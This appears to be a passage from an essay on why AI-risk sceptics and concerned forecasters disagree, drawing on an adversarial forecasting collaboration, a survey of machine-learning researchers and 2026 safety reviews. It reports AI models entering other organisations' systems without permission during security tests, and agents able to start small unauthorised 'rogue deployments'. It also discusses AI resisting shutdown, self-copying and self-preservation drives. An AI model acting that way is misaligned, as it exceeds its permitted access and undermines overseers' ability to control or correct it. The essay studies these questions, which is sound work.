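Most of that comes from Yael worrying less if METR finds nothing. The sceptics contribute little because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who saw a 20% chance of moving to 1% would already have to be at 0.2% or higher, not 0.1%. So someone can be willing to follow the evidence and still think it very unlikely that they will need to move.

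The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about this crux, which is why their median stays at 25% in the table. Some thought such abilities would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would be good news if testers caught them in time.

Progress in what AI can do mattered much less. Neither group expected to change its estimate much if AI solved new mathematics problems, which it has since done. An American economy growing by 4% a year would not have changed either group's median estimate.

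### A difference of four centuries

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

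The sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people after AI could do most of the others, robots might lag far behind software, and people might choose not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned group.

The groups' estimates were closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

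| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The periods do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. These sceptics did not think AI was safe. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The agreement has limits. On whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, the two groups' medians were 0.02% and 12%, a 600-fold difference. The longer list includes much milder outcomes, and people have even less to go on when they forecast the year 3000. Timing also affects what people should do, since someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can support safety research without wanting an immediate halt to AI development.

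### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the precedent that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

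The concerned participants were also more willing to follow a long theoretical argument to its conclusion, while the sceptics thought that reality usually turns out more complicated. One sceptic cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also found that sceptics think the world is better able to withstand catastrophes.

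One participant noticed that sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose the outcome depends on four independent events, each with an even chance of going right or wrong. The risk of catastrophe is about 6% if all four must go wrong to cause it, but about 94% if all four must go right to prevent it.

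Temperament may influence which list seems natural, but evidence can help show which is more realistic. The first list is closer to the truth if capable machines usually do what people ask, and the second is closer if they usually come to resist human control unless somebody prevents it, as Russell's coffee robot would. Researchers can study this in existing systems, although those systems may be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

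### What AI researchers know about safety

The sceptics in this project had studied the arguments for worrying about AI, but many AI researchers have not. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a dozen were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

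Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that its makers could always switch it off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

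The less concerned respondents also knew less about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is Omohundro's point that some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

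Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Learning about instrumental convergence could well make someone worry, but someone who already worries about AI has more reason to read about its dangers and will learn the vocabulary by doing so. The survey measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so the correlation between them fits both explanations.

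Career choice could also produce much of the pattern. People who fear AI may take jobs in AI safety, where they have to learn these terms. The few safety researchers in the sample almost unanimously rejected the claim that people can always turn AI off, with an average agreement of 1.29 out of 5. Only about a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well, so these few researchers could account for a good part of the difference. Looking at the academics alone would be a better test.

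The superforecasters learned the arguments and kept their low estimates, which is a reason to doubt that ignorance explains most scepticism. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four texts to read, including a passage by Russell on the dangers of advanced AI and a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This was a weak test of whether knowledge causes concern, because a few minutes' reading cannot teach anyone a research field, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

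The evidence is no better for the opposite argument about ignorance, that the most concerned respondents may be afraid because they don't understand how the systems work. A sceptic could make that argument because these respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did.

Respondents' beliefs about AI also matched what they wanted. Those who wanted people to build AGI soon tended to agree that AI can always be turned off (3.4 out of 5), while those who wanted nobody ever to build it tended to disagree (1.8). This could be motivated reasoning, but anyone who thinks AI is easy to control has a good reason to want AGI soon.

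Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how large either cluster is among AI researchers. The clusters' views also overlapped. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth agreed with both.

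### Personality and peers

The adversarial collaboration produced a few hints about personality. The sceptics tended to spend more time on each question, met deadlines more often and emailed a great deal, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be higher in openness to experience.

Neither suggestion comes from a personality test. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who earn that title through patient work on forecasting questions, so their diligence may reflect how the organisers chose them. The concerned participants may simply have had less free time. The guess about openness is also doubtful, because in the Austrian study of human enhancement, more open people were slightly more negative about mind uploading.

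Peers may also influence how people judge the danger. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would change their estimates if superforecasters did, and concerned participants would if AI safety researchers did. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if those safety researchers halved theirs.

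This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. They did not test which explanation was right. A study could do so by showing people the same new evidence and varying what they hear about their peers' reactions. If people changed their minds only when told that their peers had, group loyalty would be the better explanation.

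Neither the adversarial collaboration nor Field's survey measured personality, transhumanist beliefs or expectations of an apocalypse alongside estimates of AI risk. A study of temperament would need to measure all of these in the same people, preferably before they had heard the arguments about AI. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether anxiety had made people find the arguments convincing or the arguments had made them anxious.

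### What sceptics could learn from 2026

The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. By 2026 they had some to consider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems without permission during security tests. Claude's instructions had wrongly said that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

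METR also examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI runs without its company's permission, but could not have made it robust. That appears to fall short of the crux, which required AI to evade shutdown.

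Later in the year, METR reviewed claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

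A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Both camps can find support in these reviews. A sceptic can point out that independent testers with no product to sell judged the risk to be low. A concerned reader can answer that limited ability protects us only temporarily, especially when AI has been improving faster than most forecasters expected. The sceptic might reply that safeguards will improve too. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. Someone who expects danger may hear that an AI resisted shutdown and imagine it defying a government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a technicality.

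These reports cover the behaviour of AI models, so they cannot show whether the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds. The most direct way to find out would be to ask the same 22 people again. According to the sceptics' earlier answers, even a clear finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1%, a tenfold increase but still far below the concerned group's 20%.

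### Checks for both camps

Readers can apply one of the project's methods to themselves by writing down in advance what would change their minds, by what date, who would judge it and what their new estimate would be. For example, a reader might put the risk at 20% and see a 30% chance that METR will report self-copying AI by 2030. If that report would raise the reader's estimate to 30%, its absence should lower it to about 16%, so that the weighted average is still 20%. Someone who plans to become more worried after bad news, but not less worried if it never comes, is not treating the evidence fairly. A sceptic who would find a few quiet years reassuring has to be equally ready to become more worried after bad news.

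It helps to choose a judge both sides trust and to think for more than a few minutes. The organisers asked the concerned group what they would conclude if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Participants gave a median risk of 37% after such events when they spent about ten minutes on the question. They gave 17%, which was below their initial estimate, when they spent about an hour on a slightly different version. Some may have realised that early disasters would prompt governments to act.

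Anyone who has estimated the risk by listing the steps to one outcome can also list the steps to the opposite outcome. A sceptic would list what has to go right for people to stay in control, and a concerned person would list what has to go wrong for everyone to die. If the two methods give very different answers, the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about what happens by default, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

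*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends judging the strength of the evidence that a risk will happen separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't. A person with strong evidence on both sides and a person with none might each say 50%, but the first has a difficult judgment to make, while the second mainly needs to learn more.

Another check is to imagine the same source reaching the opposite conclusion. A sceptic who cites METR's judgment that the risk was low can ask whether they would have accepted a judgment that it was high. A reader who is worried about AI and distrusts the October review because Anthropic could have vetoed it can ask whether they would have raised that objection if the review had been alarming.
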